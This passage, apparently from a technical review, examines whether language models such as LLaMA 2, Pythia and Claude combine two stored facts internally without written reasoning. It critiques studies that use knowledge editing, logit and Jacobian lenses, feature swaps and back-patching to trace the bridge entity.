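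Some phrases may also make a two-hop question easier than it looks. Greenblatt points out in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the "17th US president" that a model can treat the phrase almost as his name. A question about the birthday of the 17th US president is then closer to a one-hop question. If models treat some descriptions of countries the same way, the first hop would be very easy for them, which could contribute to the gap between country and year questions without any link from source to target.

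### Changing a fact to see whether the answer follows

Counting documents can show only that a shortcut was available. To see whether models use one, Ju and colleagues used knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model by altering its parameters. In their example, a model answers "Asia" when asked which continent will host the next Olympic Games, because Japan is the host. The edit changes the host to France in the model. A model that works out the answer from the host country should switch to "Europe", but one that links the next Olympics directly to Asia should still answer "Asia".

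This test covered GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, with three editing methods and three wordings of each question. Depending on the model and the method, in 15 to 24 percent of all cases the edited model answered every single-fact question correctly but still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question. In roughly 9 to 12 percent, it did so for all three wordings. The old answer persisted more often when the source and target occurred together more often in Wikipedia.

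This is better evidence of shortcuts than co-occurrence alone, but a model that combines facts could also give the old answer. Some editing methods write the new fact into one layer. If the model has another copy of the old fact in a later layer and uses that copy for the multi-hop question, it will combine the facts and still answer "Asia". The link with co-occurrence favours the shortcut explanation but is not conclusive, because a model may also store more copies of facts about entities that appear often in text.

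Ju's team then tried to remove the shortcuts. For pairs that occurred together more than ten times, they located the neurons (individual units in the MLP layers) that most affected the answer to the multi-hop question and set them to zero. The share of cases with a persistent old answer fell by about 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA 2 and by less than 4 in GPT-J. The share with at least one correct answer barely changed, and it did not rise by as much as 3 points in either model.

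After the shortcut was blocked, LLaMA 2 mostly seems to have replaced its old answer with another wrong one. If the model had been able to combine the facts but used the shortcut instead, blocking it should have produced many more correct answers. However, setting neurons to zero can damage other knowledge, and the edits themselves may have disrupted the models. Many of the questions also needed three or four hops. The experiment therefore suggests that shortcuts made up for an inability to combine facts in these two fairly small models, but it doesn't establish how far this is true of larger ones.

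### Other ways to rule out shortcuts

Balesni and colleagues excluded memorised links more directly by teaching models invented facts, so that no earlier document could have connected the source to the target.

Greenblatt used real facts that are unrelated to each other. Many of the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* have a year as the intermediate answer, as the hardest cases in SOCRATES do. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37, add 1900 to get 1937, and recall that year's winner. It is unlikely to have learned a direct association between rubidium and a novelist.

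GPT-4 did nearly as badly on Greenblatt's two-hop questions as GPT-4o did on the year questions in SOCRATES, while Gemini 3 Pro answered almost half of Greenblatt's questions correctly even without filler tokens. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 18 percent without filler and 34 percent with it on three-hop questions, where a ready-made link between source and target is even less plausible. The weakness that Yang's team found with years may therefore be much smaller in newer models. However, the two tests are not equivalent, because Greenblatt relied on choosing unrelated facts to avoid such links and did not report searching training text for them, and an element's atomic number may be easier to recall than a person's year of birth. Running the newer models on SOCRATES would show how much of the improvement extends to its year questions.

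## Whether the bridge entity is represented and used

If a model answers a two-hop question by combining facts, its hidden states should encode the bridge entity while it processes the question, and its answer should depend on those states. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested both conditions on Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The source entity is the song "Superstition", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the target entity is his mother, Lula. Each prompt has a matching one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

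Yang and colleagues looked for signs of a two-hop route inside the models, even where another route had more influence on the output. They did not measure how often the models answered correctly.

### Recall of the bridge entity

To measure the first hop, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, "the singer of 'Superstition'". If x is the hidden state at that position after a given layer, the entity recall score is:

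entity recall(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), taken at the first token of the bridge entity's name

W is the matrix that normally converts the last hidden state into a score for every token. LayerNorm rescales the hidden state just before this conversion, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the log probability the model would give "Stevie" as the next word if it stopped at that layer.

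Some names score higher than others in almost any context, so one score means little by itself. The researchers compared the score for "Stevie" in the original prompt with its score in an altered prompt that no longer describes Stevie Wonder. In entity substitution, they changed the song, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'". In relation substitution, they kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A prompt passes this recall test if the original version gives the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

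In the 7-billion-parameter model, the pass rate peaked at 71 percent with entity substitution and 63 percent with relation substitution. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the peaks were 78 and 76 percent. Of the 52 prompt types, the number with a peak above 80 percent rose from 18 in the smaller model to 34 in the larger one with entity substitution, and from 21 to 38 with relation substitution. Chance may account for a little of that rise, because the larger model has more layers in which a peak can occur and some types have only a few dozen prompts.

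Relation substitution is the more informative comparison. With entity substitution, a model could pass because the word "Superstition" makes "Stevie" more likely whatever the relation. Relation substitution keeps the song in both versions, so this association alone would not make recall higher for the original. But the altered phrases are often strange. "The singer of 'Superstition'" refers to one person, whose name could well come next, while "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" refers to nobody in particular. Part of the difference in recall may come from how likely the model is to produce any name.

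The 71 percent peak also comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, since the numbering starts at zero. The entity recall score there is just the log of the model's actual probability for the next word, and there is no later layer that could use the name to find Wonder's mother. The 63 percent peak for relation substitution comes from layer 20, early enough for the model to use the name.

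### What the first token leaves open

Comparing two prompts corrects for how common the word "Stevie" is, but the score still relies on the name's first token, which Stevie Wonder shares with Stevie Nicks.

In one of the dataset's examples, the prompt is "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president" and the bridge entity is the Republic of Artsakh. The score therefore depends on "Republic" or the beginning of that word, which many other countries' official names share. The anthem's title also contains the country's name, so a model could identify the country without knowing anything about anthems. Yang and colleagues removed cases where the source and bridge were identical, but not partial matches. This type of prompt produced some of the strongest results in the study, with peak recall of 92 to 100 percent under entity substitution.

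The researchers did check that the recall score has some connection to what the model writes next. They ended a prompt with a comma, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'," where the singer's name could naturally follow. In most middle and late layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the hidden state to raise the score usually made "Stevie" more likely after the comma. But this check uses the same first token as the score, so it cannot show which Stevie the hidden state encodes.

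### Whether more recall changes the answer

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues measured how closely the model's output for the two-hop prompt matches its output for the one-hop partner. If p2 and p1 are the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, the consistency score is:

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

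H is the cross-entropy, summed over all tokens w. It is large when tokens that are likely under p are unlikely under q. Averaging both directions treats the two prompts equally, and the minus signs make the score higher when the outputs are more alike. The score doesn't depend on the right answer, so a model that has learned the wrong name for Wonder's mother can still score high by using that name consistently in both prompts.

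A model that makes the second hop should give a more consistent answer when it recalls the bridge entity more strongly. To test this, the researchers replaced the hidden state x with

x + α · ∇recall(x)

where the gradient ∇recall(x) is the direction that raises the recall score fastest and α sets the size of the change. They then calculated whether consistency starts to rise or fall as α increases from zero. By the chain rule, this rate of change is the dot product of ∇recall(x) and ∇consistency(x). A prompt passes the consistency test if the product is positive, meaning that a tiny step towards stronger recall also brings the two outputs closer together. In a model with random parameters, about half the prompts pass.

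The table gives the highest pass rate that any layer reached:

| | LLaMA 2 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test, entity substitution | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall test, relation substitution | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Consistency test | 64% | 65% | 61% |

In LLaMA 2, evidence for the first hop grew with model size, but evidence for the second hop did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap stayed about the same across GPT-3 model sizes. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap shrinks with size in newer model families, so the LLaMA 2 pattern may not hold for other models.

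The consistency test also records only the direction of the effect, so a prompt where stronger recall would completely change the answer counts the same as one where it would make almost no difference. The second hop could therefore have become stronger in the 70-billion-parameter model, on the prompts where it works, without changing the pass rate.

The pass rates also include many prompts that pass by chance. If stronger recall always helps on a share s of the prompts and the rest pass half the time, the pass rate is s + (1 − s)/2, so a rate of 64 percent implies that s is 28 percent. This is only an illustration, because stronger recall may hurt on some prompts, but it shows that the model could be making the second hop on far fewer than 64 percent of prompts.

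In the 7-billion-parameter model, the consistency test peaked at layer 30. Only one layer comes after it, so the model would have to move the information to the end of the prompt and produce the mother's name within that layer. This is possible, since attention layers store some facts too, but it leaves little room for a second hop. Pass rates were also above chance in middle layers, where the model has more layers left to look up a fact.

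Even a clear rise in consistency could come from a hidden state that makes the names of everyone associated with Stevie Wonder more likely, whatever the relation. A useful control would check whether the two-hop output about his mother moves closer to the output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" than to that for "The spouse of Stevie Wonder is".

### What the joint figure can show

Yang and colleagues count a prompt as evidence of latent two-hop reasoning if it passes both the recall test and the consistency test at the same layer. They summarise the results as about 70 percent for the first hop, 60 percent for the second and 40 percent for both, compared with 25 percent by chance for both.

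That chance level is too low a bar for showing that the hops are connected. It assumes that prompts pass each test half the time, although the separate results already show higher rates. Even if passing one test had nothing to do with passing the other, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of prompts would pass both. Out of 100 prompts, the results would look like this:

| | Passes consistency test | Fails consistency test | Total |
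|---|---|---|---|
| Passes recall test | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Fails recall test | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The consistency test has the same 60 percent pass rate in both rows, so the recall result does not help predict the consistency result. The actual figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are close to this pattern. With entity substitution, the product of the peak rates is 45 percent, and the highest joint rate was 46 percent. With relation substitution, the product is 40 percent, and the highest joint rate was 38 percent. The comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it gives little sign that the two results are linked.

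This doesn't count against a connected pathway either. The consistency test shows what would happen if recall became stronger, which need not depend on how strong recall already is. Suppose a model does chain the two hops, and each sometimes fails for its own reasons. If the first works on 70 percent of prompts and the second on 60 percent, both will work on about 42 percent. Two unrelated effects would produce the same number, so the joint figure adds almost nothing to the separate ones. The evidence for a connection comes from the consistency test alone, because there the researchers calculated how a change in recall affects the output.

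Some prompt types gave much higher joint rates. According to the paper's abstract, the model uses the reasoning pathway in more than 80 percent of prompts of these types, but the threshold behind this claim is 64 percent (80 percent times 80 percent). In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded this threshold with entity substitution and 9 with relation substitution. Prompts asking for the anthem of the country with a given capital had rates of 66 to 82 percent across all three models and both substitutions. The variation between types fits the conditional reading and agrees with the later shortcut-free test, where success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity.

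Yang and colleagues note that their figures may underestimate latent reasoning because they examined one position and one layer at a time. A model could represent the bridge entity across several positions and layers, or reach the same fact in another way.

### Replacing Texas with California

A stronger test is to replace the bridge entity and see whether the model's answer changes to fit the replacement. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The source entity is Dallas, the bridge is Texas, and the target is Austin, which the model gave a 98 percent probability.

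The researchers first needed to find how the model represents Texas. A single neuron in an MLP layer usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the MLP layers using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features respond to a recognisable concept. For a particular prompt, they traced how the active features influence each other and the output, dropped those with little effect, and grouped similar ones by hand. They call the result an attribution graph.

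The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a two-step route. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate another group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the two groups make "Austin" more likely, partly by acting directly on the output and partly through features that promote that word.

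An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features that promote naming a capital barely changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those promoting features and left the Texas features almost unchanged. The model therefore seems to work out the place and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

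For the swap, the researchers ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places:

| Features added in place of Texas | Prompt that supplied them | Strength added | New answer | Probability |
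|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State containing Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | State containing Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Province containing Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Country containing Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Empire containing Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

None of the cities in the second column is the capital of its region. If the added features had just carried over the city from the other prompt, the model should have answered "Shanghai" or "Oakland". It named the capital each time, as expected if later layers apply the second relation to the bridge entity. This experiment goes well beyond the consistency test on LLaMA 2, which only calculated whether a tiny change would push the output in the right direction.

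The features for places outside the United States needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features may fit less naturally into a computation about states. Strong interventions can also push a model into conditions that do not arise in ordinary use. The swaps show that a different bridge entity can change the answer, but they don't measure how much the original answer depended on Texas.

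The attribution graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses real two-step reasoning alongside this shortcut. When the researchers swapped Texas for California, the Dallas features stayed active, but the probability of "Sacramento" reached 97 percent. The direct path therefore could not keep the answer at "Austin" against an intervention of that strength.

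### How far one graph can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They describe these examples as existence proofs that the mechanism occurs at least sometimes. The Dallas result is evidence that models sometimes combine facts latently, but it cannot show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku does so. The question is also easy, because Dallas and Texas are both very well known.

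The graph leaves out much of what the model does. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the differences go into error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so the graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended there.

Some of the apparent confirmation is also automatic, because the researchers hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence. They chose the feature groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

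*ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic method for labelling attribution graphs, reports that Arora and colleagues (2026) found very similar steps for the Dallas question in an open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to one company's model, but the evidence still comes from the same question.

### Swaps on a larger set of questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a test of how often such swaps work, using 50 two-hop prompts on three newer Anthropic models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The bridge entity, spider, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its top answer from 8 to 6.

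The researchers located the bridge entity with a new method called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns a hidden state into a list of words, but it first corrects for how later layers transform that state. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones, then averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix J. The lens multiplies the hidden state by J, then converts the result into word scores as the model normally would. Averaging over many prompts picks out information that tends to make a model output a word, immediately or later, in many contexts.

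Each token in the vocabulary then has its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector. To swap two concepts, the researchers calculated how much of each concept's lens vector was present in the hidden state and exchanged the two amounts. If V is the matrix containing the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the new hidden state is:

h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Here h is the original hidden state, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. The researchers made this swap at every position in the prompt and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity.

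After the swap, the answer that fitted the new bridge entity was the most likely word in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are not comparable with the 61 to 65 percent from the consistency test, because half of all prompts would pass that test by chance, while an arbitrary change to a hidden state would rarely make one particular new answer the most likely word.

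The lens vector for "spider" might contain information about the number 8. If so, swapping it for the "ant" vector could insert the answer directly, without a second hop. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing two swaps at different depths, one between bridge entities and one between answers. If the bridge swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the bridge entity before it worked out the answer.

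Another experiment tested whether the answer follows the relation in the prompt. The researchers used prompts that name a country, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". When they made the same swap from France to China for each prompt, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A hidden state that only favoured words associated with China could not easily produce the right kind of answer each time. These prompts name the country, so they test only the step from the bridge entity to the target.

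Across 16 relations and several kinds of entity, this swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The shortcut-free test showed a similar contrast between countries and years, but here the method may be the cause. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model may handle small numbers in a form that the lens vectors for number words do not capture.

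*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports mixed results from a small test of similar interventions in models that process images and text. Given the Canadian flag, a model had to name the country's capital and the administrative division that contains it. Changing the model's internal representation of the country changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same type of intervention failed when the question asked for the code of the airport serving the capital.

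### Which part of the representation matters

Finding a bridge entity in a hidden state does not show which part of that state affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues examined this with 90 two-hop prompts. For each bridge entity, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the hidden states from these prompts and subtracted the average for all the bridge entities, which gave them a vector representing the entity without using the Jacobian lens.

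They split this vector in two. The lens component is the part that a combination of 25 lens vectors can reproduce, and it accounts for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. The remainder is everything else. They then swapped each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | New answer in first place |
|---|---|
| Single lens vectors, as in the earlier experiment | 60% |
| Lens component only | 61% |
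| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the lens component held at its original value | 6% |

The lens component had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. Most of the remainder's effect seems to have been indirect, because it almost disappeared when the researchers held the lens component fixed. The remainder may lead later layers to rebuild the lens component, which then changes the answer. A classifier that decodes Stevie Wonder from a hidden state could therefore be relying mostly on information that has little direct effect on the answer.

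To test whether models need the information in lens vectors, the researchers removed the ten most active vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In Sonnet 4.5, the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. The intervention may have removed the source entity or the relation along with the bridge entity, so it does not show that losing the bridge entity alone caused the failures. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if writing reduces the need to hold intermediate results internally.

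Like the entity recall score, the Jacobian lens is limited because each of its vectors belongs to a single token. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the example of "photo", which might indicate photoperiodism or several other concepts. Names such as John Lennon usually take more than one token, so the method suits a bridge entity like "spider" much better. The lens also works best in the middle and later layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and could miss a bridge entity that the model identifies and uses in earlier layers.

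The failed swaps are therefore hard to interpret. In the 30 percent of trials where Sonnet 4.5 did not give the new answer, it may have reached its original answer without using the bridge entity, or the lens vector may have captured that entity poorly. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all 50 questions correctly before any intervention, so the swaps provide evidence about how it reaches correct answers but very little about why models fail.

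## When the bridge entity is resolved too late

The swap experiments provide evidence mainly about correct answers. To study failures, Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it had learned both facts. They propose that a model often fails because it works out the bridge entity too late. The second hop cannot start until some hidden state represents John Lennon, and the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse.

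This late-resolution hypothesis is a specific version of the conditional reading. It identifies an internal fault and implies that giving earlier layers the information that arrived too late could repair it.

### Sorting the questions

Biran and colleagues built their 82,020 questions by picking bridge entities with many facts in Wikidata, pairing a fact leading to each entity with a fact leading from it, and turning the pairs into phrases using handwritten templates. They tested four of Meta's LLaMA models and two models from the open Pythia family.

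To remove shortcuts, they gave each model two prompts per question, each missing part of the question, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10 to 14 percent of the questions. They did not search training text for documents that mention both source and target, as was done for SOCRATES, so some of the remaining correct answers may still depend on a learned link between the two.

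For each model, the researchers then drew two sets of cases. In the wrong cases, the model answered both single-fact questions correctly but the two-hop question incorrectly. In the correct cases, it answered the two-hop question and the first single-fact question correctly, whether or not it could answer the second one. The researchers sampled up to 50 wrong and 100 correct cases for each type of bridge entity, which gave 202 to 595 wrong and 172 to 656 correct cases per model.

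Because of this sampling, the sizes of the sets don't measure accuracy. The sets also contain different questions, and an entity type that a model handles badly may supply few correct cases. Models differ greatly in how well they handle countries and years, so a difference between the two sets could come from the mix of questions. Comparing correct and wrong cases within each type would avoid this problem, but the published averages pool all the types.

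### The proposed pathway

Biran and colleagues describe a pathway with three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model works out the bridge entity at t1, the last token of the source entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information from t1 to t2, the last token of the prompt.
3. In the later layers, the model works out the target entity at t2.

Most of the evidence for the order of these stages comes from Patchscopes. In every model, the bridge entity became decodable at t1 before the target entity became decodable at t2. In correct cases, the average gap was about 4 to 9 layers.

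The researchers also converted the update from each attention and MLP component at t2 into word scores. In 68.5 percent of LLaMA 2 13B's correct cases, at least one MLP update gave the top score to the word the model went on to write. At least one attention update did so in 28.8 percent. MLP updates did this more often than attention updates in 11 of the 12 comparisons across models and sets. In LLaMA 2 13B, the first such MLP update came on average at about layer 33 of 40, so the model's later layers do help to produce answers. The hypothesis can therefore only be that late layers lack some of the facts the second hop needs, not that they hold no facts.

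Biran and colleagues tested the transfer from t1 to t2 with attention knockout. They stopped t2 from attending to t1 in windows of seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the model lost its correct answer. They also counted it as a sign of transfer if Patchscopes could decode the bridge entity at t2, or if the bridge entity was the top-scoring word in an attention or MLP update there. At least one of these three signs appeared in 78 to 97 percent of correct cases and 71 to 95 percent of wrong ones. They give no separate percentage for knockout, so it is unclear how often blocking attention changed an answer.

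Knockout also does not show what information passes between the two positions, and Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at t2 in only 34 to 75 percent of correct cases. In three of the four LLaMA models, the target entity became decodable at t2 earlier, on average, than the bridge entity. The two averages cover different cases, but they suggest that the second hop can begin without a decodable bridge entity at t2.

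The wording of the prompt may explain this. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, point out that in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the source entity. So the model has "spouse" available at t1 and could start looking for Lennon's spouse there before passing anything to t2.

### How much later the bridge entity appears

LLaMA 3 8B fits the late-resolution hypothesis best. The bridge entity was decodable at t1 in 46 percent of both correct and wrong cases, so its presence did not distinguish them. But it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was correct and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The other models show a less consistent pattern:

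| Model | Layers | Bridge decodable, correct cases | Bridge decodable, wrong cases | Mean first layer, correct | Mean first layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

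Biran and colleagues conclude that models generally resolve the bridge entity later in the cases they get wrong. This is true of four models, but the delay is only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B and less than 3 percent of the model's depth in LLaMA 3 70B. LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B resolve the bridge entity earlier in the cases they get wrong, so lateness does not explain failure in every model.

LLaMA 2 7B and Pythia 12B differ more in how often the bridge entity appears than in when it appears. Some of their wrong answers may come from a first hop that failed altogether. The layer averages cannot show these failures because they include only cases where Patchscopes found the bridge entity.

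An average could also hide a real deadline. For each question, the bridge entity has to appear before the layers that hold the second fact, and those layers may differ from fact to fact. Correct and wrong cases could therefore have the same average even if the bridge entity appeared too late in more of the wrong ones. Testing this would require locating the second fact for each question and comparing its layer with the layer where the bridge entity appears, which Biran and colleagues did not do.

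They did find a second difference in timing. In five of the six models, information began to pass from t1 to t2 earlier in wrong cases than in correct ones. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first sign of transfer came at layer 10.2 on average in correct cases, just after the bridge entity appeared, and at layer 7.5 in wrong cases, well before it appeared. Attention may therefore sometimes collect information from t1 before that position represents John Lennon.

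However, the scoring makes early transfer easier to detect in wrong cases. When the researchers blocked attention in these cases, they counted any change in the generated text, including a change from one wrong name to another, whereas in correct cases they counted only the loss of the correct answer. The looser rule for wrong cases may explain some of the difference in timing.

### When the target entity is there too

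In 33 to 65 percent of wrong cases, Patchscopes recovered the target entity itself at t2:

| Model | Target decodable, correct cases | Target decodable, wrong cases | Mean first layer, correct | Mean first layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 73% | 47% | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 71% | 33% | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74% | 40% | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 86% | 50% | 30.7 | 35.9 |
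| Pythia 6.9B | 80% | 65% | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 77% | 52% | 13.5 | 17.2 |

If the model had run out of layers before the second hop, the target entity should be missing from its hidden states. Patchscopes may have created some of the recoveries of the target entity, since a state that encodes only "spouse" and "John Lennon" could lead the reading run to produce "Yoko Ono". But the model may also have completed the second hop and then given another name a higher score.

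In each of the four models where the bridge entity appeared later in wrong cases, the target entity was delayed even more, by 1.3 to 5.2 layers. A slow first hop therefore seems to be only part of the problem, and something between the bridge and the answer seems to be slower too.

Yu and colleagues found evidence of competition between names. They studied 568 chains of three people in LLaMA 2 7B, using prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the bridge entity is his mother, Maria, and the target is Leopold. The model favoured the target in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge in 42.4 percent, and the first person's own spouse (here, Constanze) in 5.3 percent.

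They then traced which neurons raised the score of each name. When the model answered with the bridge entity, it drew more heavily on the position of the word "mother". The hidden states there are the same as in the shorter prompt "Mozart's mother is", because this kind of model computes each position only from the text up to that point, so in the upper layers they favour "Maria". When later positions copy this information at about layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 are left to combine Maria with "spouse". Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more.

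On this account, resolving the bridge entity late causes errors for a different reason than the one Biran and colleagues propose. The final layers do hold some of the second fact, but too few layers remain for the target to outscore the bridge entity. This would explain why the target can be decoded even when the answer is wrong. It would also make the bridge entity a common wrong answer.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report a similar tendency in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. They classed 36 percent of 200 two-hop examples as cases where the model stopped at the bridge entity. For instance, when asked for the head of state of a country it first had to identify as France, LLaMA 2 7B answered "France".

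In one example of late resolution, LLaMA 2 7B was asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, and it answered Los Angeles or New York. Using the logit lens, the researchers found the bridge entity, the United States, only in the last layer. But in a question about the performer of "I Feel Love", the bridge entity, Donna Summer, never appeared clearly. In the French example, the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers, but more weakly than when the prompt named it. Late resolution is one of several faults that can produce a wrong answer in the same model.

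### Back-patching

To test whether later layers lack knowledge that earlier layers hold, Biran and colleagues tried sending hidden states back through the earlier layers. Back-patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state v at one position after a source layer s.
2. Run the same prompt again, and at an earlier target layer t, replace the hidden state at the same position with v.
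3. Let the model continue from layer t and write its answer, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step.
4. Repeat this for different pairs of layers with t < s, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the correct answer.

If a model identifies John Lennon at layer 15 but stores his link to Yoko Ono in layer 10, copying the state from layer 15 into layer 8 would make his name available by layer 10.

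The researchers tried this separately at t1 and t2:

| Model | Wrong cases tested | Repaired by patching t1 | Repaired by patching t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

Between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers could therefore be corrected without new facts or further training. These figures do not measure accuracy in use, because the researchers needed the correct answer to identify which pair of layers had worked, and a user would not have it.

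The correct cases stayed at 100 percent because the same generous rule counts a correct answer as preserved if a single pair leaves it intact, even if hundreds of others make it wrong, so the result does not show that back-patching is harmless.

The number of attempts also makes some success likely by chance. A model with 32 layers has about 500 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent probability p of producing the correct answer for reasons unrelated to late resolution, the expected repair rate over n pairs would be

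1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each pair of layers had an independent 0.1 percent chance of repairing a failed answer by accident, trying every pair in a 32-layer model would repair 39 percent of failed answers, close to the rates for LLaMA 2 7B. Real pairs are not independent, since neighbouring layers have similar states, so trying many pairs may have a smaller effect. The same chance per pair would also give about 96 percent for LLaMA 3 70B, which has about 3,200 pairs, but the measured rate was only 58 percent. This simple model of chance therefore fits badly across models, though some of the repairs could still be accidental.

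Biran and colleagues report no control that would estimate how many. One such control would copy states from unrelated questions using the same pairs of layers. Another would back-patch wrong answers to single-fact questions. If back-patching repaired those answers just as often, the benefit would have little to do with combining facts.

The pattern of successful layers is some evidence that the successes weren't purely due to chance. In LLaMA 2 13B, copying states from upper layers into lower ones worked best at t2, as the hypothesis predicts. But at t1, the successful states came mostly from lower layers. If the bridge entity had appeared too late at t1, states from upper layers should have been more useful. The researchers suggest that the t1 patches give the model another chance at the first hop, which would fix a different fault from finishing that hop too late.

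Repair rates also do not follow the delays in the bridge entity's appearance. Pythia 6.9B had the highest rate, 66 percent at t1, although its bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in wrong cases than in correct ones. LLaMA 3 8B had the longest delay but a rate of only 39 percent at t1. Differences between the models may obscure the relationship, but the two measurements should agree more closely if both reflect the same fault.

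Back-patching could also help just by giving the model more computation. In arguing against a fixed order of hops, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers the related interpretation that back-patching makes up for weak recall in the early layers. At t2, the copied state may already contain Yoko Ono, in which case another pass might only strengthen an answer that was losing to another.

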